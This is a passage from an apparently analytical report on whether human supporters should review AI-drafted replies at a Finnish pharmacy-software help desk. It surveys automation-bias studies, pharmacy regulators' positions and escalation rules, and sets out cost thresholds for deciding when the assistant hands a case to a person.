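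If a person can't find the AI's error, making her responsible for the decision may do damage of its own. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines accidents in highly automated systems and how the media covered them. One was the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots lost control. Elish argued that blame tends to settle on the nearest human operator, even one who had limited control over what the system did. She called this a moral crumple zone because the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

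A support desk could easily produce the same result. If a support worker reviews a case in name only, the ticket shows her name but not the conditions she worked under, so she gets the blame rather than whoever set those conditions.

Having a human make the final decision can also weaken earlier safeguards. The International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP) explains in its toolkit that in the United States, AI tools that only support clinical decisions often need no proof of safety before use, because regulators count on a "human safety net". The clinician must then make sure that the tool is safe and effective. This division of labour is reasonable if she can detect the tool's failures. If she can't, the tool can be used with neither proof of safety nor an effective human check.

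British pharmacists already have some reason to worry about who would be blamed for mistakes. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Complex and largely uncharted* takes its title from NHS England's 2025 description of liability for "ambient scribes", programs that draft clinical notes from a consultation. There is little case law on these tools, and the article predicts that, for now, the clinician or the employer will be held liable for mistakes.

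The accountability argument therefore supports giving responsibility to whoever has control, which does not require a person to sign every reply. A supporter can fairly be held responsible for a check that she had the means to make. The manager who set her pace should be responsible for it, and whoever decided which questions the assistant may handle alone should be responsible for that decision.

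### The case against human review

The arguments so far compare the assistant with a careful supporter who has time. In practice, supporters get tired and have to deal with queues and closing hours, so an opponent of human review can fairly insist on comparing the assistant with supporters working under those conditions.

Supporters make mistakes too. Ståhlberg found that staff had handled similar problems differently in several categories of old tickets, and she notes that they often work by trial and error, so the first suggestion may fail. Some of this variation is harmless, because a problem can have more than one solution. But her test can't show whether the assistant was worse than the supporters, because she scored it against the solutions they had recorded, and it could have lost marks for finding a better one.

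A reviewer may also spoil answers that were correct. Suppose that a share *e* of drafts contain an error, that a reviewer catches a share *d* of those, and that she introduces an error into a share *f* of the correct ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In an invented example, 2% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer spoils 0.5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 20 are wrong and she spoils about five of the other 980, so she has to catch at least five of the 20 to break even. If the assistant improves until only two drafts in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer with the same habits does more harm than good even if she catches both. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but they aren't. Five confusing answers about paper sizes would be worth accepting to stop two that gave the wrong person access to prescriptions. A company can also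 lower *f* by asking reviewers to change a draft only when they have found evidence against it. Still, the benefit of review shrinks as the assistant improves, while its drawbacks remain the same.

Checking takes time. At Pharmadata's volume of roughly 180 tickets per working day, three minutes of checking per ticket would take nine hours, more than one employee's full day. A supporter who spends her morning confirming answers about printers has less time for the pharmacy whose dose dispensing has stopped. Ståhlberg suggests that Pharmadata should measure drafting and handling times in a later phase, so nobody yet knows how much of the time the assistant saves would be spent on proper checking.

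The argument is strongest when the support desk is closed. A pharmacy that opens for 60 hours a week and has a support desk for 40 of them has nobody to ask for a third of its opening hours. Suppose a pharmacist can't open a child's antibiotic prescription on a Saturday afternoon. The assistant could suggest moving her smart card to another reader, which might solve the problem in a minute. If a supporter must approve that suggestion first, she won't get it until Monday. A company that compares the assistant with its best supporter will miss this, because no supporter is available on Saturday.

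For a suggestion like that one, the opponent is right. The pharmacist can see at once whether the other reader works, and if it doesn't, she has lost a minute. The argument is much weaker when the user can't see the error. The employee who heard that dose packing was "running again" could not tell that nobody had arranged the acute pack, and a faster answer would only have given her false reassurance sooner. A company also has options for Saturdays other than an unsupervised assistant or no answer at all. It could pay a supporter to be on call for a short list of urgent problems, or have the assistant tell the pharmacist to contact a doctor on duty when the question concerns treatment.

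The overall harm from delay is largely a guess. Ståhlberg didn't measure the supporters' error rate or count patients who went without medicine because a desk was closed, and the professional bodies discussed below don't give these figures either. Opponents of human review therefore can't assume that the harm is large, though its defenders still have to allow for some harm from waiting.

### Which premises depend on evidence

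Two of the premises are value judgements that few people would reject: whoever decides a case should know the relevant facts, and someone should be accountable for harm. Most of the others are empirical, and a company could test them for each task in its own operations.

| Premise | How to test it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't read the relevant state | List its connections and permissions | Hidden system state is no reason to involve a human in that task |
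| The supporter can read it in time | Time the lookup; check her access | Handing her the case adds delay without adding information |
| Wrong answers read as well as right ones | Ask pharmacy staff to pick out the wrong ones | Staff can reject bad answers themselves |
| Wrong answers sometimes cause harm | Count errors by task and severity | Sampled checks may be enough |
| Reviewers catch a useful share of errors | Plant known errors among the drafts | Approval is nominal review, and the company should redesign it or drop it |

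The table leaves out the premise that only an individual who makes the decision can be held accountable for harm, because this is partly a legal question that no experiment at a support desk could settle. Where the law allows a company to be liable, the argument supports making a named person responsible for the assistant, but not requiring someone to approve each answer.

The most important premise is that reviewers catch errors. If they catch very few, fluent mistakes are no longer a reason to have reviewers, and accountability becomes a reason not to, since a signature would expose the supporter to blame without protecting the patient. The argument from hidden system state would still hold, because it relies on the supporter looking something up rather than finding faults in a finished text. Experiments give some cause for concern about how many errors human reviewers catch.

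### What pharmacists' organisations say

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and pharmacies in Great Britain, set out its position in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* in April 2026. The GPhC says that pharmacists and technicians remain personally accountable for their decisions when they use AI, and must be ready to explain how they exercised their judgement. It expects them to know a tool's limitations and to review its output for accuracy, bias and misleading information.

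Pharmacy owners share responsibility with the individual who uses an AI tool. They must make sure that the tool is safe and suits its purpose, assess the risks, arrange training, keep monitoring the tool, and be able to demonstrate all this to inspectors. The GPhC doesn't assess AI tools itself. Britain's medicines regulator covers those that count as medical devices, but an assistant for software questions may well not be one, in which case the owner's own checks matter more.

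The professional bodies hold a similar view. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement* quotes Tase Oputu, president of the Royal College of Pharmacy, who welcomed the regulator's statement and said that pharmacists "remain accountable for the decisions they make". The PDA (2026), which calls its approach "Professional-in-the-Loop", said when announcing its guidance that AI may influence professional decisions but can't take responsibility for them. It wants more oversight the closer a system comes to influencing a clinical decision, and sees less direct clinical risk in administrative uses such as stock control.

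FIP's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, a policy statement from August 2025, has the strongest wording. It says that pharmacists "must always supervise and validate any AI process" related to the provision of health care. Yet FIP also expects AI to take over manual data entry and billing, and thinks this could reduce errors. Whether these positions conflict depends on whether billing is "related to the provision of health care", which the statement doesn't specify. An error in the reimbursement rate can affect care if the patient can't afford the medicine and leaves without it.

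FIP also asks governments for clear rules on liability, including plans for keeping services running when systems fail, and wants every organisation that deploys AI to name a person or team responsible for overseeing it. Naming a responsible person or team fits the accountability argument better than individual sign-off does, because they can change how the assistant works.

These documents set out a duty for pharmacists to review what AI produces, but they offer no evidence that reviewers find the errors. The PDA also has its own interests, since it runs a union and arranges indemnity insurance for its members. Those members benefit if pharmacists keep control of professional decisions, and suffer if they are blamed for tools they can't control. Its support for professional oversight is therefore to be expected, though this doesn't make its advice wrong.

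The statements concern pharmacists and their teams, and none gives a software supporter authority over a professional decision. They support leaving the decision to dispense a medicine with the pharmacist, but they are much weaker grounds for having a supporter approve an explanation of an error message.

The GPhC expects pharmacists to review an AI tool's output, but a pharmacist can do so only if she knows that AI produced it. The PDA is concerned that pharmacists may rely on such output without realising that AI contributed. This could happen with the support desk when an AI assistant drafts a reply and a supporter approves it, because the reply may reach the pharmacy under the supporter's name. The company would have to tell the pharmacist that AI drafted the reply, and preferably also what the supporter checked.

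## Over-reliance on automated suggestions

Researchers have tested how well people notice wrong suggestions from prescribing alerts, pill-recognition software and, more recently, language models. Most participants were doctors, pharmacists or students, so the percentages below are only a rough guide to how software support staff would perform.

### Omission and commission

Over-reliance means accepting automated suggestions more often than their reliability warrants. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a **commission error** when they follow wrong advice, and an **omission error** when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

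Both kinds of error can happen at a support desk. In the earlier login case, the supporter made a commission error by approving a draft that blamed an expired certificate when the card reader had failed. Approving a draft that says dose packing is running again, but leaves out the call about an acute pack, would be an omission error. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since every sentence in the draft may be true. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that to catch an omission, the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

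Relying on a system can be reasonable. If an assistant gets 99 of 100 printer questions right and an error wastes a minute of the pharmacy's time, a supporter who approves its drafts after a quick read is using her time well. People can also trust a system too little. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes "algorithmic aversion", in which people stop trusting a program after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans. A supporter with this attitude would rewrite correct drafts and ignore correct warnings.

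Counting how often people agree with a system doesn't show whether they were right to agree. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two rates. The first is how often people who were wrong switch to the system's correct answer, and the second is how often people who were right keep their answer when the system is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always accepts the system's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always refuses it scores the reverse.

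### Prescribing alerts in 2017

Lyell and colleagues' experiment predates the common use of language models, but it measured both kinds of error against a baseline without automated help. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient.

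The system gave no alerts for three patients and correct alerts for three others. For the remaining three, it gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and warned about a safe one instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine | Wrongly left out a safe medicine |
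|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The incorrect alerts did a lot of damage, even though students could check them with one click. But the missing alert and the false alarm always occurred together. A student who had acted on the false alarm may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking, so the 77.8% may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone.

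Without any alerts, the students also missed about half (49.1%) of the unsafe medicines, so unaided human review is not a very high standard. If alerts flag a share *p* of the unsafe medicines, students would miss 8.3% × *p* + 77.8% × (1 − *p*) of them, which is below 49.1% once *p* exceeds about 0.41. Even a fairly poor alert system would therefore reduce the total number of misses, assuming the students' behaviour stayed the same. But the unsafe medicines it failed to flag would be more likely to reach the patient than without the system.

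### Pharmacists checking pills

Two papers from the University of Michigan report on a single trial in which 30 American pharmacists looked at photographs of filled medicine bottles and decided whether the contents matched a reference picture. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) analyses the decisions. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI help. For half of them, the AI showed ticks and crosses for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions by the model, which showed how certain it was.

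The model normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. The researchers chose images on which its advice was right only 79% of the time, so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. The table shows the share of the pharmacists' decisions that were correct.

| Situation | No AI | Ticks only | Ticks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong medicine, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
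| Right medicine, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right medicine, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty protects pharmacists against advice to approve the wrong medicine. Such advice was the most dangerous situation in the trial, but each pharmacist met it only twice. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the accuracy rates of 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, so the conclusion rests on a difference of two decisions.

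The evidence on false alarms is firmer, because each pharmacist saw 16 of them. Wrong advice to reject a correctly filled bottle made pharmacists in both groups less accurate than they were without AI, though the comparison is imperfect because the images they checked without AI were different. In a pharmacy, this error usually leads to a second check rather than to a patient getting the wrong pills.

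Over-reliance was much weaker here than among the medical students. This may be because the pharmacists were qualified, but the difference in tasks may matter as much. The pharmacists had both photographs on the screen, and their average decision with AI help took between five and nine seconds, whereas the students had to open a reference work and read it.

Tsai and colleagues analysed eye movements from the same sessions. Pharmacists looked first at the reference picture in 74% of trials without AI, but with AI they looked first at the ticks and crosses in about 42%. When the advice was wrong, however, they spent longer on the photograph of the filled bottle, a median of 1.30 seconds instead of 0.81, which suggests that bad advice made many of them look again.

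Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram, while Tsai and colleagues prefer the simpler display, partly because pharmacists who saw the histogram looked at the filled bottle for longer. Tsai's team interprets this as a sign of mental burden, but it could equally be a sign of careful checking.

### Drug dispensers in Tanzania

In *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking*, Salim, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied eight dispensers at accredited drug shops, who have much less training than pharmacists. Each read ten case descriptions and chose one of four possible illnesses. A tablet then showed an "AI" answer, picked at random from the other three. The dispenser could change her mind, after which the interviewer, a doctor, announced a "correct" answer. This answer was meant to influence how accurate the tool seemed and was not necessarily the right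 diagnosis.

The dispensers switched to the tool's answer in 20 of 80 cases (25%), although the tool gave no reasons. One dispenser made seven of the 20 switches, and another never switched. Salim and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that develop such tools, consider this rate very high.

The figure is hard to interpret. The dispensers' own first answers were right only 31.25% of the time and the random tool was right 27.5% of the time, so switching reduced their accuracy only slightly on average. They also had some reason to trust a tool that a doctor seemed to confirm. The study shows that people with little confidence in their own answer may replace it with an unexplained one, but with eight participants in an artificial setting, it can't show how often this happens at work.

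### Trials with language models

Errors in a language model's advice affect even doctors trained to use such models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult unaltered answers from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult answers into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients.

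Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given correct advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used it. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether physicians do worse with partly wrong advice than with none.

Chanda and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, then showed them the answers and sources of an assistant called CORA and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. In the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 31 times (65%). Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

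An experiment with mammograms found a far larger effect, although it used a simulated AI product rather than a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A supporter who has just approved a long run of good drafts may be in a similar position.

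### Studies that found little or no over-reliance

Who takes part probably explains some of the variation between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks that suited their work. Several of the others used paid online workers, who had little knowledge of the task and little reason to take care. Supporters are experts on the software, so they may resist wrong advice about a menu better than wrong advice about a dose.

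Low figures can also come from the way researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. But this error could not occur in some of the 560, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. By the same method, Chanda and colleagues' physicians would have a rate of only 2% (17 of 736). Among the 48 cases in which a physician was right and the AI wrong, the rate was 35%. A company that measures its own reviewers should count only such cases, because a low overall rate may mean that the assistant is seldom wrong.

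Studies of real clinical work are somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but this doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong one.

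Clinicians also leave many AI drafts unused. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. Low use may reflect distrust or poor drafts as much as careful review, but some evidence suggests that clinicians choose well. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated error checker to 1,570 drafts. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded.

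A few subtle errors were nevertheless more common in the drafts that clinicians used. For example, failure to tell the patient to seek more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common. The difference is small, and clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending. Still, one would expect this pattern if reviewers reject drafts that look bad and keep those that only leave something out.

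AI can also help professionals find more errors. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested pharmacists on 91 invented prescribing scenarios. A later review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, reports that pharmacists with a language model found about 32% more drug-related problems than pharmacists alone, and that the model alone did worse than the pharmacists.

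### What the catch rate means for 1,000 drafts

If an assistant writes 1,000 drafts and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 40% lets 30 through.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Catch rate | Corrected | Sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |

The number of corrections is a misleading measure of the assistant's quality. A manager who sees corrections fall from 40 to 20 may conclude that the assistant has become twice as good, when the reviewer is actually catching half as many of its errors. The reviewer could make the same mistake because she doesn't know about the errors she missed. In the second row, the assistant appears to her to be wrong 2% of the time rather than 5%, which gives her a reason to check even less.

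The last row shows what happens if the company improves the assistant so that only 20 drafts are wrong, and the reviewer relaxes as a result, catching 40% of the wrong drafts instead of 80%. The pharmacies then receive 12 wrong answers instead of 10.

An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors get through. Of the 50 wrong drafts, 30 might contain an obvious mistake, such as a menu that doesn't exist, and 20 a plausible one. A reviewer who catches all 30 obvious errors and half of the plausible ones has a catch rate of 80%. But the ten errors that reach the pharmacies are all plausible, and the staff there are also least likely to notice that kind.

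### Why a finished draft invites over-reliance

A supporter can approve a finished draft with a click, but correcting it may require her to open the log, phone the pharmacy and write a new reply. When a case arrives without a draft, she has to diagnose the problem herself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

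A draft also influences people who do edit it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who revised AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. One participant added an action missing from the draft's description of a scene in the film *Tangled*, but kept the draft's "the woman" for Rapunzel. Most editors left some subtle errors in place. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who edited scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones, although this could be partly because the AI-generated text needed less work.

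For a support desk, the main danger is that the draft changes the question the supporter asks. When a pharmacist can't log in, there are several possible causes. Once the supporter reads in the draft that the pharmacist's certificate has expired, she only has to judge whether that is plausible, and it usually is. She is even less likely to think of something the draft doesn't mention.

Reviewing drafts can work well when the reviewer has her own source of information. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who check such notes can usually compare them with a recording or their own memory of the consultation, but a supporter has to open the log to make a similar comparison.

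A handover without a draft takes longer, and unaided people also make many errors, as the medical students did. None of the experiments described here compared handovers with and without a draft at a support desk, so the size of the difference there is unknown. Leaving out the draft makes the most sense when it is likely to be plausible but wrong, for instance because the answer depends on hidden system state.

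### Displayed uncertainty

Telling people to be careful seems to achieve little. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study had explicit instructions to check every alert, and the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course. A display that shows which suggestions deserve suspicion is more promising, because it directs the reviewer's attention to particular cases.

The pharmacists' histogram provides only weak evidence for this, but a larger trial with a language model supports it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six invented patient cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating,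 which was the average of ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two cues together, so its results can't show which one helped. The ratings also give little protection against errors from hidden system state, since the other models can't see it either. A green light on such a draft would make things worse. A support desk could instead base its warning on a known fact, such as the assistant's lack of access to the certificate record.

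### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests language models as security auditors, summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw the system's answer reduced over-reliance. At a support desk, the supporter might have to enter a short diagnosis, such as "certificate valid, reader not responding", before the system's draft opens.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not always prevent over-reliance. The Tanzanian dispensers decided first and still switched to a random answer a quarter of the time, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians also decided first. This order can also make people distrust the advice too much. Lester and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's advice after making their own decision agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. The order may affect overall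 accuracy less than one would expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a 2026 randomised trial in which AI advice improved diagnoses both as a first and as a second opinion.

A supporter who writes her own diagnosis before reading the draft also loses much of the time the draft was supposed to save. That loss is reasonable for a question about access rights, but not for one about paper size.

### Cited sources

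Assistants that search stored documents can show which passages they used, so a reviewer can check the answer against them. Chanda and colleagues studied this kind of checking by asking physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer before they made a final decision.

| Physician's judgement of the sources | Switched to a correct answer | Kept own correct answer against a wrong one |
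|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who found the sources supportive were more likely to accept good advice, but also much more likely to accept bad advice. The groups in the last column are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random. Physicians who were already inclined to change their minds may have rated the sources more favorably, so the table doesn't prove that the sources caused them to switch.

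Chanda and colleagues' explanation is plausible, though. A source can be about the right disease or medicine and still lack the fact needed to answer the question. Similarly, a draft about a price change could cite a genuine Kela instruction from last year that gives the old deductible. The reviewer would approve the outdated figure because the instruction has the right heading and its amount matches the draft.

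*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. A citation should therefore point to the exact sentence or log entry that proves the claim, with its date. If neither exists, the draft should include a note saying so rather than a citation to something on the same topic.

### Planted errors

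A company could insert drafts with known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many she catches. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Ordinary records can't be used to measure her catch rate because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. The test needs a fair number of planted errors. Catching 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%, while catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to roughly 66% to 90%.

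It is less certain that planted errors also keep reviewers alert. The medical trials used deliberate errors to measure over-reliance, not to reduce it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in drafts, but its reviewers were language models. These models looked up about seven fewer facts when they were told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%. If human reviewers respond the same way, frequent errors and honest feedback might correct their impression that the assistant is nearly always right, but this has not been tested.

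Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble the ones that matter, including the omission of a necessary step. Otherwise reviewers will get good at spotting less important errors, such as references to menus that don't exist. The system must also block any planted draft that a reviewer approves, so that wrong instructions don't reach a pharmacy.

### Limits on workload

Experiments only partly support the idea that busy reviewers rely more on automated suggestions. Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a significant difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth than those of experts who weren't under time pressure.

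These experiments lasted for a few tasks or a single session, so they are weak evidence of how a supporter performs in the sixth hour of her shift. The case for limiting workload also doesn't depend on automation bias. Someone who needs three minutes to check a log can check 20 drafts an hour, and if her manager expects 40, she will have to approve at least half of them without a full check, however alert she is. In *Counting the Bandages*, the language models that reviewed drafts caught none of the planted errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People's results will differ in the details, but they can't notice a plausible wrong figure without looking it up either.

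A company can make checks faster by showing the relevant log entry beside the draft, and can make rejecting a draft as easy as approving it. It can also reduce the number of drafts that need review by letting the assistant answer harmless questions alone and pass cases it shouldn't draft to staff. This requires rules that sort the cases before anyone has seen the answer.

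## Escalation rules and how one assistant followed them

An escalation rule sets a condition under which the assistant must hand a case to a human to decide. Ståhlberg drew up five such conditions for the Pharmadata desk and based her assistant's instructions on them. A request that meets any one of them goes to a supporter. She chose this strict version and accepted that the assistant would answer fewer questions.

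### The five criteria

| Criterion | The assistant may answer | The assistant must hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | One system, or several steps with written instructions | Several systems without a clear procedure, or troubleshooting beyond the documented steps |
| Risk | No effect on compliance, privacy or safety | Regulated data, patient safety, or a change that nobody can reverse |
| Clarity | The user's aim and the procedure are explicit | (Same text as in the column to the left) |
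| Documented source | Verified instructions exist in the company's guides or old tickets | No documented solution |
| System permission | Reading or advice, and the user has the permissions she needs | Changes to data or settings that go beyond what the user can do |

A pharmacist's question about how to reset her password meets none of the conditions for a handover, but a request to delete prescription data meets the risk condition no matter how well a guide describes the steps.

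The clarity row contains a mistake. Both columns describe a clearly defined request for information and give the same example, "How do I reset my password?", so an assistant following the table would have to both answer this question and hand it over. Only the body of the thesis defines an unclear request, as one where the user hasn't specified what she wants or the assistant has little confidence in its interpretation. Ståhlberg also lists conflicting information as a reason to hand over. The mistake in the table is probably a copying error, but anyone who pastes the table into an assistant's instructions will include it.

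Some of the other criteria are hard for an assistant to apply. The assistant can't see whether a user has the necessary permissions, so it has to ask or guess. The criterion about sources gives an old ticket the same weight as an official guide, although Pharmadata's support staff had sometimes solved similar problems in different ways.

The escalation rules depend most on the risk criterion. The pharmacy employee mentioned earlier asked whether a man's dose packing was running after his stay in hospital. Her question was clear and concerned one system, a guide covered the procedure, and answering it changed nothing, so it passes four of the five criteria. It could go to a human only under the risk criterion, and only if the assistant treats a yes-or-no question about a status as a question about patient safety.

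### Missed and needless escalations

An assistant can break its escalation rules by answering a case that the rules required it to hand over (a missed escalation) or by handing over a case that it could have answered safely (a needless escalation).

A company has to count missed escalations and unnecessary escalations separately, because an assistant can easily avoid one error by committing the other. An assistant that hands every question to a human never misses a case, but it saves no work. One that never hands over a question may still have an acceptable overall accuracy. If 30 of 100 questions require a human, an assistant that answers all 100 makes the right decision about escalation 70% of the time, even though it misses all 30 questions it should have handed over.

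A missed escalation is also the more serious error because it can harm a patient, while a needless one takes up a supporter's time and makes the pharmacy wait. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted a missed escalation as five times as bad as a needless one, and checked how their results changed at ratios from 1:1 to 20:1. They present 5:1 as an assumption rather than an estimate of clinical harm. That ratio may be about right for a rejected invoice but is far too low for a question about a dose.

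### When a handover is worth its cost

A company can work out a ratio for its own cases from four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the assistant's answer is wrong
- *C*, the cost of a wrong answer
- *R*, the cost of having a human handle the case, including the pharmacy's wait
- *m*, the human miss rate, or the share of the assistant's errors that would still get through after a handover

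If the assistant answers, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If it hands the case over, the company pays *R* and still bears an expected cost of *p* × *m* × *C* from the errors the human misses. Handing over is therefore cheaper if *p* × *C* is greater than *R* + *p* × *m* × *C*, which simplifies to

*p* × *C* × (1 − *m*) > *R*

Suppose a supporter's time and the delay cost €8 (*R*), she misses 20% of the errors (*m*), and a wrong answer costs €20,000 on average. The break-even probability of error is 8 ÷ (20,000 × 0.8), or 1 in 2,000. The assistant should hand the case over unless its answer is more than 99.95% likely to be right. The threshold is very different if errors cost less and *R* and *m* stay the same.

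| Cost of a wrong answer | Hand over if the probability of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| €5 | Never worth it |
| €100 | 10% |
| €1,000 | 1% |
| €20,000 | 0.05% |

All these values are invented, and the cost of a wrong answer is especially hard to estimate. If the true figure in the last row were €200,000, the threshold would be 1 in 20,000.

The formula also implies that the company should hand over fewer cases when its supporters are tired. If they miss 60% of errors instead of 20%, the threshold in the last row doubles to 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since handing a case to someone who won't find the error achieves little. But a manager who gets this result should first find out why her supporters miss so many errors.

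The idea predates language models. In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow showed that a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should refuse to classify one if its probability of being right falls below a threshold that depends on how harmful an error is compared with a refusal. Researchers call this the reject option. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same kind of threshold for language models. In the notation used here, the model should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − *R*/*C*. Their version assumes that the human is always right, which makes little difference in the example (99.96% instead of 99.95%) but would matter a lot if *m* were 0.9.

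"Learning to defer", a method that David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the human's mistakes into account. The program uses past cases to learn where the human does well, and passes her the cases she is likely to handle better than it would. In the formula, *m* varies from case to case. For a failed login, a supporter has a low miss rate if she can open the log, and a much higher one if the log belongs to a national system she can't access. Training such a program requires reliable records of how supporters handled many individual cases. Pharmadata's old tickets are a poor substitute, because a closed ticket doesn't prove that the advice worked.

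*p* is the hardest quantity to obtain. A language model can output a confidence figure, but a threshold of 1 in 2,000 requires that figure to be accurate to a few hundredths of a percentage point. Estimating *p* from past performance is also hard, because showing with 95% confidence that an assistant's error rate is below 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 answers without a single error. Pharmadata recorded roughly 290 dose dispensing tickets in six and a half weeks, so collecting 6,000 would take more than two and a half years, and the model, the software and the rules would all have changed by then.

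For severe errors, a confidence threshold is therefore unusable in practice. A company needs a fixed rule that sends certain kinds of cases to a human however confident the model is, and an ordinary program outside the model has to enforce it. Ståhlberg's assistant had rules, but they were part of its instructions, so the language model had to decide when they applied.

### The test at Pharmadata

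Ståhlberg's Copilot Studio assistant ran on a model from the GPT-5 generation. She told it to provide first-line support, reply in the user's language and hand over any request that exceeded the criteria. She wrote 100 test queries in Finnish, distributed them across the support categories in the same proportions as the real tickets, and typed them in one at a time.

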